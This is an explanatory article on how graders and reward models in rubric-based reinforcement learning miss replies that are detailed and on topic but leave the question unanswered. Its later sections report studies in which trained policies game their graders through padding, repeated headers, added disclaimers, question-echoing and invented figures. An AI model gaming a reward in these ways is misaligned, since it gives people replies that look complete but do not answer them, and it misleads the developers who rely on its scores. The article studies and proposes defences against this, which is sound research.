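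According to Zhang and colleagues, models that rewrite questions often make them look specific by citing guidelines, glossaries or documents that don't exist or that the model being trained can't consult. The model that writes the rubric then has no facts to put in it, and the rubric tends to reward refusing to answer.

Their solution takes key points from the answers of several strong models and builds a realistic scenario around one or two of those points. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with a level of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre. On 10 of its 13 criteria, some sampled replies passed and others failed. Training on questions rewritten this way raised the Arena-Hard score to 76.5, compared with 73.6 for scenarios written without key points. It also raised scores on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning by an average of 6.3 points, though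 strict instruction-following fell slightly.

The new question was easier to grade, but it no longer asked for an amount, as the user had. One new criterion requires the reply to rule out natural causes of a high level, and another requires it to consider outside sources of the hormone. A reply could meet both without giving a safe level. Across all the rewritten questions, the share of criteria that checked a specific fact fell from 66.6% to 37.7%, while the share that checked a chain of reasoning rose from 5.9% to 24.6%. This shift may be why the gains carried over to tests of reasoning. A developer who wants a model to get better at answering "how much?" should also check that each rewritten question still calls for the same type of answer as the original.

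### A typed rubric for the emissions question

"How much did the company cut its emissions between 2020 and 2025?" is already specific enough for a precise rubric, provided that the question writer has the figures. Here is one possible version:

| What the reply does | How the grader checks it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the cut in total emissions, with a unit | A model extracts the amount, and a rule accepts 18% to within 1 percentage point or 9,000 tonnes to within 500 | 0.8 |
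| Adds the totals for 2020 and 2025 | A rule compares them with 50,000 and 41,000 tonnes | 0.1 more, if the amount is right |
| Names the source of the figures | A judge compares it with the company's report | 0.1 more, if the amount is right |
| Gives only a range, no wider than 10 percentage points | A rule checks that it contains 18% | 0.4 |
| Says that it doesn't know, and gives no amount | A judge | 0.1 |
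| Gives a wrong amount or range, or says that emissions rose | A rule for amounts and a judge for the rest | −1 |
| Anything else | None needed | 0 |

The two tolerances match, since 1% of 50,000 tonnes is 500 tonnes. Reply B scores 0.9 and a bare "18%" scores 0.8. Reply A scores 0, and would still score 0 if it listed twice as many measures. "I don't know" scores 0.1, so training can teach a policy to give that answer when it lacks the figures. An invented "30%" scores −1. If *p* is the policy's chance of being right, a bare amount has an expected score of 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.1 only when *p* is above about 61%.

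The rubric works only if the question writer's assumptions are right. If the company's emissions had gone up, the writer would have to give the corrective answer full marks. If the asker also wanted to know how the company made the cut, the rubric would have to score the measures separately.

### Developers' published guidelines

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes when a model may be unsure. In the 2025 versions, a confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The emissions rubric likewise scores "I don't know" above an invented figure, which right-or-wrong grading does not do.

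Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, deals more with what the asker wants. It tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of its examples, a user who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, so replying with a single word may be too literal. This is again the problem of mention-some answers, and the document leaves Claude to judge from the context how many instances are enough. It also discourages deliberately vague answers.

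Neither principle settles how to grade reply A, which isn't vague and may contain only true statements. A grader will place it in the middle of OpenAI's ranking, below even a hedged right answer, if it treats the reply as "no answer", but at the top if it checks only whether the statements are true.

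## Specific detail that leaves the question unanswered, and whether graders notice

Reply A to the emissions question mentions heat pumps, depots and trained staff but omits the amount asked for. It can still pass both a grader that checks for truth and one that checks for detail. To find out whether graders notice the omission, we need to measure how much of the question a reply answers separately from how much other information it contains.

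### Bits about the question

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the asker only needs to know which of four bands the cut falls in (under 10%, 10% to 20%, 20% to 30%, or over 30%) and considers them equally likely. The bands are the cells of the question's partition, and the entropy is 2 bits. The amount a reply resolves is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

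Reply B puts the cut at 18%, which leaves one band and resolves all 2 bits of uncertainty. Reply A shows that the company made some effort. If that moves the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy falls to 1.97 bits, so the reply resolves about 0.03 bits.

Reply A still contains plenty of information about the world. Suppose the asker thought the number of heat pumps was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 64, the number of depots anything from 1 to 8, and the number of staff any multiple of 100 up to 3,200. If the three numbers are independent, learning them resolves 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 bits of uncertainty. More exactly, a reply has surface specificity when it gives a lot of information about the world but resolves almost none of the entropy over the question's cells. If the question had been "What did the company do about its emissions?", the cells would have been the possible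 lists of measures, and the same 14 bits would have counted towards the answer.

The result also depends on the asker. The detail in reply A is superficial for most people who would ask the question, but an engineer who knows how much a typical heat pump or solar-powered depot saves might use it to narrow the cut to two bands, which would resolve one full bit of uncertainty.

This measure has two weaknesses. It doesn't account for truth, so an invented "30%" scores as high as reply B if the asker believes it. And as with yes/no questions, it gives zero to a reply that moves someone from 20% to 80%. Relative entropy, Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), where *q*ᵢ are the probabilities after the reply, fixes the second problem. It gives that reply 1.2 bits and scores replies A and B the same as before, because the asker started with equal probabilities.

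A developer could estimate these quantities by prompting a model for its probabilities before and after it reads a reply, without showing it the reference answer.

### Other ways of not answering

The table applies the measure to other replies to the emissions question. For "Significantly", the probability of the lowest band is assumed to fall to 0.1 and that of each other band to rise to 0.3.

| Reply | Bits resolved | Concrete detail | Kind |
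|---|---|---|---|
| "They went from 50,000 tonnes to 41,000" | 2 | Some | Indirect answer |
| "By more than a tenth" | 0.42 | Little | Partial answer |
| "Significantly" | 0.10 | None | Vague |
| Reply A | 0.03 | A lot | Surface specificity |
| "We don't publish that figure" | 0 | None | Open refusal |
| "We moved our head office to Leeds in 2022" | 0 | Some | Irrelevant |

The indirect and partial answers resolve far more of the question than reply A does. We can fix a vague answer by making it more precise, but reply A would still lack an amount even if it gave the model number of each heat pump.

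The refusal and the remark about Leeds resolve even less than reply A, but they are less likely to mislead. Someone who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, and most people would notice that the head office has nothing to do with emissions. Reply A is on the right subject and contains numbers, so someone in a hurry may not notice that it doesn't answer the question.

### Politicians, and easier questions

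Psychologists have studied this behaviour in people, especially politicians. In 1994 Peter Bull proposed criteria for what counts as a reply, based on the form of the question. A yes/no question needs a yes or a no, or something equivalent. A question with a word such as "who", "when" or "why" needs the missing person, time or reason. A question that offers alternatives needs a choice between them. By these criteria, reply A is a non-reply, however much detail it contains about emissions.

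Bull and Kate Mayer found that in eight television interviews from the 1987 British general election, Margaret Thatcher didn't reply to 56% of the questions and Neil Kinnock didn't reply to 59%. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites later figures from Bull, in which politicians gave explicit replies to 39–46% of questions in televised interviews and other people to 70–89%. Interviewers often ask politicians questions to which any direct answer would offend some voters, so the gap doesn't show that politicians are unusually evasive by nature.

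People can also fail to answer a question without meaning to evade it. In 2002 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. One of their examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students then judged their happiness by their love lives.

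Anyone who doesn't know how much a company cut its emissions will find it easier to say what the company did, and may answer that question instead. Similarly, a grader may judge whether a reply is informative and on the subject, which takes only a quick read, instead of whether it settles the question, which requires working out what a complete answer would contain. Models and people can both make this mistake, but not necessarily for the same reasons.

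### Nine labels for political answers

Researchers have tested whether language models can recognise evasive answers. In Task 6 of SemEval 2026, part of a yearly series of language-processing competitions, teams classified answers that four US presidents gave in interviews. Thomas and colleagues, who organised the task, collected 3,445 question-answer pairs from 287 interviews. People gave each answer one of nine labels, which fall into three groups. The table gives a possible reply to the emissions question for each label.

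| Group | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | "By 18%" |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | "They went from 50,000 tonnes to 41,000" |
| | General | "We made real progress" |
| | Partial | "Our offices cut theirs by 30%" |
| | Deflection | Reply A |
| | Dodging | "We have the best staff in the industry" |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | "I won't discuss that before the report is out" |
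| | Ignorance | "I don't know" |
| | Clarification | "Do you mean only our factories?" |

Reply A fits "deflection" best because it stays on topic but shifts to a different point. In *PolERo*, Ștefan and Nisioi (2026) apply the same labels to 3,574 answers by Romanian presidents and give a real example. When asked whether forests were a matter of national security, one president replied that they were a matter of national spirit and that he was confident of changing things for the better.

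People find deflection hard to identify consistently. Agreement among Ștefan and Nisioi's three annotators was 0.86 for explicit answers but only 0.46 for general ones and 0.36 for deflection, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the models' errors on these labels may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

Teams in the competition could predict the group, the label or both. The score was the average F1 over the groups or labels, so rare ones counted as much as common ones. If annotators disagreed about an answer, a prediction that matched any annotator's choice counted as correct.

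| Position on the leaderboard | Three groups | Nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The higher scores for groups don't show that a model can tell implicit answers from deflections, as a grader must. The ambivalent group contains both, though implicit answers settle the question and deflections don't. A model could put every answer in the right group and still be unable to separate reply A from "They went from 50,000 tonnes to 41,000".

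In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Tran and Dinh (2026) analyse the errors of their best system on the public test set, which used the model Grok-4-Fast with step-by-step reasoning. It labelled 42% of implicit answers as explicit, which would do little harm in a grader, since both kinds contain an answer. Its errors on answers that ignored the question are more worrying. It recognised only 19% of them and labelled roughly another fifth as implicit, finding an answer where people had found none. Tran and Dinh suggest that step-by-step reasoning can lead the model to read specific intentions into vague political language.

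Models can also label answers as evasive too often. When Ștefan and Nisioi gave Llama-3.3-70B an example of each label, it classified 79.5% of the English answers as deflection. It scored 0.38 on nine labels in English and 0.31 in Romanian. Newer models did much better, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 in English and 0.67 in Romanian. These test sets were different from the competition's final one.

The competition's winning team chose one of the nine labels first and then looked up the group it belonged to, instead of predicting the group directly. Thomas and colleagues call this the most effective strategy in the competition. In Ștefan and Nisioi's tests, the same change raised GPT-5.4's score for groups in English from 0.70 to 0.76, although it made one other leading model worse. It may therefore help to ask a grader what a reply does before asking whether it answers the question.

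More context helped too. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim, 2026) compared prompts that contained only the question with prompts that also included everything the interviewer said in that turn. The longer prompts raised the language models' average score for groups by 4.7 points out of 100. The systems' most common error was still confusing clear replies with ambivalent ones, a distinction the human annotators also disagreed on.

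In the Romanian data, politicians' general, partial and deflecting answers tended to be much longer than their direct ones. A grader that favoured long replies would tend to favour answers that left something out. But none of the nine labels records how much concrete detail an answer contains, so these results can't show whether detail itself misleads a model.

### Grading without the question

Removing the question tests more directly whether a grader uses it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this on reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Removing the problem changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps did.

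They also measured the practical effect. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose the best one. The researchers then repeated the selection without the problem in the reward model's input, and again with a different problem in its place. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four tests.

| Reward model | Solver alone | With the problem | Without it | With the wrong problem |
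|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, choosing from 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, choosing from 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing from 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The two Skywork models chose almost as well without the problem, but the Llama model lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and rely less on understanding the problem than people have claimed.

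For our purposes, the experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. All the candidate solutions were attempts at the same problem, so seeing the problem couldn't help much in choosing between them. A mathematical solution also tends to restate the quantities it starts from, which lets a reader reconstruct much of what was asked. The reward models clearly used the problem when they had one, because giving them the wrong problem made their choices worse than giving them none. Given the wrong problem, the Llama model's choices were slightly worse than the solver's unaided answers.

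So these reward models do react when a solution doesn't match the problem, but the mismatch in the experiment was large because the solution belonged to another problem. Reply A is on the same subject as the emissions question and differs only in giving another kind of information than the question asks for. Nobody can tell from tests on mathematics alone whether a reward model would react to this smaller mismatch.

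### Does extra detail raise the score?

A small test with an everyday question had a more favourable result. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models so that the score at each point in a reply predicts the final score, which lets a developer see which words raise or lower the predicted score. One of these models, based on Qwen3-32B, scored five replies to "What is the capital of Italy?"

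| Reply | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | Highest final score of the five |
| "It is Rome" | Falls at the first words, then rises sharply at "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" | Falls after "Rome", then partly recovers |
| "Rome, GA" | Falls after "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The City of Love" | Falls after "Rome" |

The shortest correct answer scored highest, and true but unnecessary detail lowered the score. When the question was "Give me the first 10 numbers of the Fibonacci sequence", another of Nikulkov's reward models penalised a reply that continued to an eleventh number. More detail therefore doesn't always raise the score, although Xu and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between reward scores and length.

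The Italian example is a single question with a well-known answer, and all five replies contain the word "Rome". It shows that one reward model gave lower scores to replies that added to the answer. A test of specific detail that leaves the question unanswered would need a sixth reply that is detailed and true but doesn't name the capital, such as "Italy has 20 regions and about 59 million people".

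RewardBench 2, a larger test, comes closer to this. It gives a grader four replies to each prompt and checks whether the grader prefers the right one, so guessing scores 25%. Its Focus section tests whether the grader can pick out a good reply that stays on the topic of an ordinary question. Its Precise IF section tests whether the grader notices that a reply breaks an exact instruction, such as a ban on a particular letter. The table gives results for trained reward models. The Qwen3 figures come from Nikulkov, who trained those models, and the Skywork figures come from the benchmark's leaderboard.

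| Reward model | On topic (%) | Exact instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 75.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, standard training | 91.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Nikulkov's training | 93.9 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 89.3 | 45.6 |

The best of these models nearly always prefer a reply that stays on topic, but they usually fail to pick the one that follows an exact instruction. Reply A is on topic but doesn't give the amount that "how much" requires. If graders do as poorly on this requirement as on exact instructions, they will often miss the problem. This is only an inference, since neither part of the benchmark checks whether a reply has the right answer type.

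### Guessing the question from the reply

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, propose a grader that doesn't judge the reply at all. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

1. Give a language model the reply without the question.
2. Ask it to infer the instruction most likely to have produced that reply.
3. Reward the reply according to how closely the inferred instruction resembles the original.

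If *x* is the original instruction, *y* is the reply and *x*′ is the instruction that the model infers from *y*, the reward is the F1 score for their words:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = F1(*x*, *x*′) = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in *x* + words in *x*′)

The calculation ignores capitalization, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". FLIP needs no reference answer or rubric, and it seems well suited to detecting specific detail that leaves the question unanswered. Someone who reads only reply A would probably guess that the question was about what the company had done.

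On the Focus part of RewardBench 2, FLIP helped small models considerably. Thirteen models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 59.6% with FLIP. When the same models acted as ordinary judges and ranked all four replies, they averaged 27.3%, barely better than guessing. Part of that gap arose because the judges often gave no usable verdict. Among usable verdicts only, the averages were 61.3% with FLIP and 40.8% for judging. The advantage almost disappears for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7% with FLIP and 76% as a judge. The trained Skywork model in the table above scores higher than both, but its training needed millions of human and machine preferences.

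FLIP did much worse on exact instructions, where the small models averaged 23.3%, slightly below chance. One reason may be the way it compares words. The emissions question has 11 words, not counting "the", and only two of them, "how much", show that the answer should be an amount. The table lists questions a model might infer from different replies.

| Reply | Inferred question | Words in common | Reward |
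|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | "What has the company done to become greener?" | 1 | 0.11 |
| Reply A, starting "To cut its emissions between 2020 and 2025" | "What did the company do to cut its emissions between 2020 and 2025?" | 9 | 0.78 |
| Reply B | "By how much did the company cut its emissions?" | 7 | 0.74 |
| Reply B, starting "Between 2020 and 2025" | "How much did the company cut its emissions between 2020 and 2025?" | 11 | 1 |

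FLIP gives reply A a low reward. But adding an opening phrase that repeats part of the question raises its reward from 0.11 to 0.78, above reply B's, even though reply A still contains no amount. Reply B scores higher again if it also mentions the dates. A bare "18%" would score lowest, because a model could infer almost any question from it. Wang and colleagues designed FLIP for longer replies and left one-word answers out of their tests, so it couldn't reward "Rome" as Nikulkov's model did.

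Wang and colleagues chose word overlap because it worked best. Across four reward models, it averaged 37.4% on the benchmark, compared with 36.1% for a measure of similarity in meaning and 31.8% for asking a much larger language model how alike the two instructions were. They argue that measures of meaning give too high a score to instructions that are related but different. For example, "List three causes of the French Revolution" is close in meaning to a request for an overview that concentrates on the causes, but in their wording the two requests share only four words and score 0.53 on word overlap.

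That works when a change in the request alters many words, which isn't the case in one of Wang and colleagues' own examples. If a reply names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, a model may infer that the question was about China. They count this as a success for FLIP, but "What animal symbolises the US?" and "What animal symbolises China?" still share three of their four words, so the reward is 0.75.

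A policy might also learn to raise its reward by repeating the question. Wang and colleagues checked for this after using FLIP to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of replies that copied the whole prompt fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that paraphrased it hardly changed (34.3% to 35.3%). Copying therefore wasn't a problem in that run. They didn't measure whether training made the model more likely to give the kind of information a question asked for.

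A developer could adapt FLIP to catch reply A by comparing answer types before comparing words. If the original question calls for an amount and the inferred one calls for a list of actions, the reward would be zero, even if the questions share words. The grader still couldn't tell a right amount from a wrong one, because "The company cut its emissions by 30%" and "The company cut its emissions by 18%" would produce the same inferred question.

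## Whether training teaches models to look complete

No published study seems to have trained a model and then counted how often its replies give the wrong type of answer, such as a list of measures in reply to "how much?", so the evidence is indirect. A simple experiment would be to train one model with a general judge and another with a grader that checks the answer type, then count how many of each model's replies to "how much" questions contain an amount.

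The closest work concerns refusals. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a policy learns from its grader how readily to answer new questions and which kinds to refuse. Twelve rejected answers can be enough to make a policy stop answering a whole kind of question, even though it can still answer them correctly when it can't refuse. A grader's errors on a few questions can therefore change how the policy handles every similar question, though here the policy answers too few questions rather than giving the wrong type of answer.

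Training can also produce the opposite of reply A. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a policy learns to earn whichever part of the reward it can. If it can't yet solve a problem but can put a number in a box, as the format requires, it learns to produce confident, boxed, wrong answers. Similarly, a policy rewarded for stating any percentage may learn to invent one.

### Reward without improvement

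*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the most detailed evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training graded the policy's replies against the same rubrics. On replies from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both domains.

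Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Domain | Share of new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
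| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel rejected 65% of the grader's new credits, so about two thirds of the policy's apparent progress was false. These figures cover only new credits, not everything the grader had passed. The rejection rates for versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a larger policy didn't avoid the problem.

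Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% in 200 steps, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Both policies ended up scoring higher than the original model, so the training taught them something useful.

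Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. But the measure uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't show that the rubric's author forgot to ask for the amount.

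### What graders accept instead of an answer

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. The researchers had one language model describe why the grader had made each mistake and another sort the descriptions, which fell into three patterns. The table shows how each pattern could lead the grader to credit reply A, the one about heat pumps, solar-powered depots and trained staff.

| Pattern | Share of false credits | Possible criterion | Why a grader might credit reply A |
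|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | "States how much emissions fell and what the company did to cut them" | It says what the company did |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | "States that total emissions fell" | The measures make a fall seem likely |
| Imprecise match | 29.4% | "States that total emissions fell by 18%" | It is about cutting emissions and contains figures |

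In most imprecise matches (21.1% of all false credits), the grader gave credit for covering the topic without making the required claim. In the rest, it accepted a related but different concept. An example would be crediting a cut in emissions per product as a cut in total emissions.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Telling the grader to be careful isn't enough, since the grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should help more, because the grader then can't accept the list of measures in place of the amount.

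These figures don't show how often the missing content was the answer itself rather than a secondary point. An example in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) is closer to the emissions case. A patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. The reply notes that guidelines differ between regions but gives no frequency. It also fails to ask where the patient lives, which the rubric requires, yet the grader credited it with asking.

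Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit" and tested how common it is. They took 1,000 replies that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that one criterion required. For comparison, they also had it delete only generic statements. Two graders then marked the replies again.

| Grader | Still credited without the required content | Still credited without the generic statements |
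|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the content that the criterion required lowered the credit GPT-4o-mini gave by only 11 points more than removing filler did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some replies, but these graders would look reliable only if it had done so in most of them. This is the strongest sign so far that a grader can have the right criterion and still pass reply A.

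### Covering more and answering less

A more accurate grader doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader with the original model. When the panel judged the replies by the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged them without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges without rubrics also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

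| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

"Completeness" on this scale means covering the relevant topics, which a response can do without answering the question. A long account of the company's energy use, transport and staff training could score well without saying how much emissions fell. Relevance, which the judges defined as staying focused on the question, is closer to what an asker needs, and it fell by about as much as completeness rose.

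The comparison was somewhat harsh on the trained policy. The judges had instructions to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter reply that was fully accurate. The trained policy's replies were nearly three times as long as the original's (5,778 characters on average, up from 2,086), so they had more room for errors. Among replies to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to contain more false claims, but the *share* of their claims that were false hardly changed. Length may therefore explain part of the fall in factual correctness, but it doesn't excuse the loss of relevance.

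The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly reward a reply for what it contains and rarely penalise its faults. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second.

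Rewarding presence is sometimes necessary. The criterion that a rubric for the emissions question most needs, "States that emissions fell by 18%", does so too. But other criteria are easier to meet. The policy's success rate rose from 25.6% to 60.4% on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, but only from 21.1% to 33.7% on specific statements of fact. If an amount is one criterion among many, a policy can score higher by adding everything else than by giving the amount. In the bicarbonate example, a reply without a dose outscored one that gave only the dose.

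This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the replies improved. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

All the judges were models, too. When the researchers compared them with medical and science experts on other replies, the strong grader and the panel's members matched the experts about equally well, each scoring around 80 out of 100. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong grader may therefore be disagreements between equally good judges. The weak grader scored lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and the steady rise in its rejected credits is harder to explain this way.

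### Longer answers that are still right

Training can make a model's answers longer without making the model worse at answering questions. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward came from a grader, also called SanSi, which compares short candidate answers and gives each a probability of being right. The grader can run its layers once or repeat them up to eight times, and more passes make it more accurate. The reward did not use the correct answers. After training, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the model's answers to 3,000 test questions against the correct answers.

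| Measure | Before training | Reward after one pass | Reward after eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 37.0% | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) | 39.5 | 29.1 | 47.3 |
| Exact match | 32.5% | 9.6% | 32.2% |

With the one-pass reward, the answers became twice as long. A developer who looked only at exact matches would have concluded that training had ruined the model, although it gave as many correct answers as before. The judge allowed extra detail but rejected answers that listed several candidates, so the correct answers weren't just lists of guesses.

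The total stayed steady even though results changed on some kinds of question. With the one-pass reward, the share of correct answers rose by 11.6 points on questions that follow a chain of facts and fell by 6.8 points on one kind of comparison. To see what training changed, developers should break the results down by kind of question even when the average hasn't moved.

Gan and colleagues show that length alone is poor evidence of evasion, but the policy in their experiment had little opportunity to evade. The answers were only a few words long, and the grader mostly compared different attempts at the same short answer. The policy had no list of criteria that it could satisfy by adding material around the answer. The medical rubrics contained many such criteria, which may be why longer replies did more harm there.

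### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to vary which criteria count, so that the rubric is harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step and scored every reply to a prompt on the rest. A policy can then no longer earn the same marks each time with a single trick, such as opening every reply with a tidy list.

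They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria gave these results late in training:

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
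| Criteria that only the training grader credited | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Late in training, the policy's replies without dropout were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science reply reached the length limit. Dropout reduced this padding and preserved some substance. On science questions, for instance, it helped more with criteria that asked for comparisons or limitations than with those that asked for examples. But it mainly slowed a decline. The best score during training was only 0.3 points higher with dropout in medicine and 2.3 points higher in science, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would get much of the benefit without dropout.

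Dropout can't catch a missing amount, because it neither rewords the criteria nor adds new ones. Suppose a rubric for the emissions question has six equally weighted criteria. Reply A meets every one except "states the amount", while reply B meets that one and two others. If the grader keeps three criteria at random, reply A scores higher on 13 of the 20 possible selections, reply B scores higher on 1, and they tie on 6. Their average scores are 5/6 and 3/6, the same as on the full rubric.

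Dropout could even do harm with a better rubric, one that gave the amount enough weight for reply B to win. Dropping half the criteria would remove the one for the amount on about half of the steps, so the developer would need to exempt that criterion from dropout.

### Attacking the rubric before training

If the rubric doesn't ask for the amount, somebody has to notice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search for such gaps before training starts:

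1. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task.
2. A judge that hasn't seen the rubric checks that the failure is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to detect the failure.
4. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the change.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and suits the emissions question well. Reply A is the kind of answer the attacking model searches for, because it gets full marks under the careless rubric that required figures and measures but no amount. The obvious fix is to add "states how much total emissions fell" to the rubric.

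Repairing rubrics worked better when a model wrote out a flawed answer than when it only described possible faults. The researchers measured how often each kind of rubric gave the better of two replies the higher score. The rate was 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics, 71.7% for rubrics repaired from descriptions alone, and 77.1% for the full method, about three points above the best rival method. Rubrics grew very little, from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one set of questions, so the gain came from better criteria rather than from adding more.

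Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style, but some leads were tiny, such as 42.4% against 42.2%. The gains under length control suggest that the repairs do more than discourage padding.

If the judge doesn't have the company's figures, however, a policy can still satisfy the repaired rubric by inventing an amount.

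### Checking that the content is there

Fan and Yoon address both the rubric and the grader during training. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the reply meets it, whether the reply contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports the reply. Only the lowest score counts, so a reply with no amount should earn nothing for "states the amount", even if the judge tends to score generously. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy keeps failing. It also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

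They add a check that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model reads the reply and answers multiple-choice questions about facts that a good reply should contain. The researchers keep only questions that this model can't answer without the reply. For the emissions question, it might have to choose between cuts of 8%, 18%, 28% and 38%. It could easily choose correctly after reading reply B, but would have to guess after reading reply A. Repeating the question's wording got reply A a high score from FLIP, which infers the question from the reply, but it wouldn't help on this check.

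On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, the full method raised three models' accuracy by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points over standard training on a fixed rubric. The best alternative training algorithm achieved much of that gain, coming within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the full method. The PubMedQA experiments didn't use the multiple-choice check, so they can't show whether it works.

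On two other medical tests, removing the checks for content and evidence lowered scores by 1.2 and 2.6 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered them by 3.2 and 4.4. Each figure comes from a single training run. None of these scores measures how often a policy left the question unanswered.

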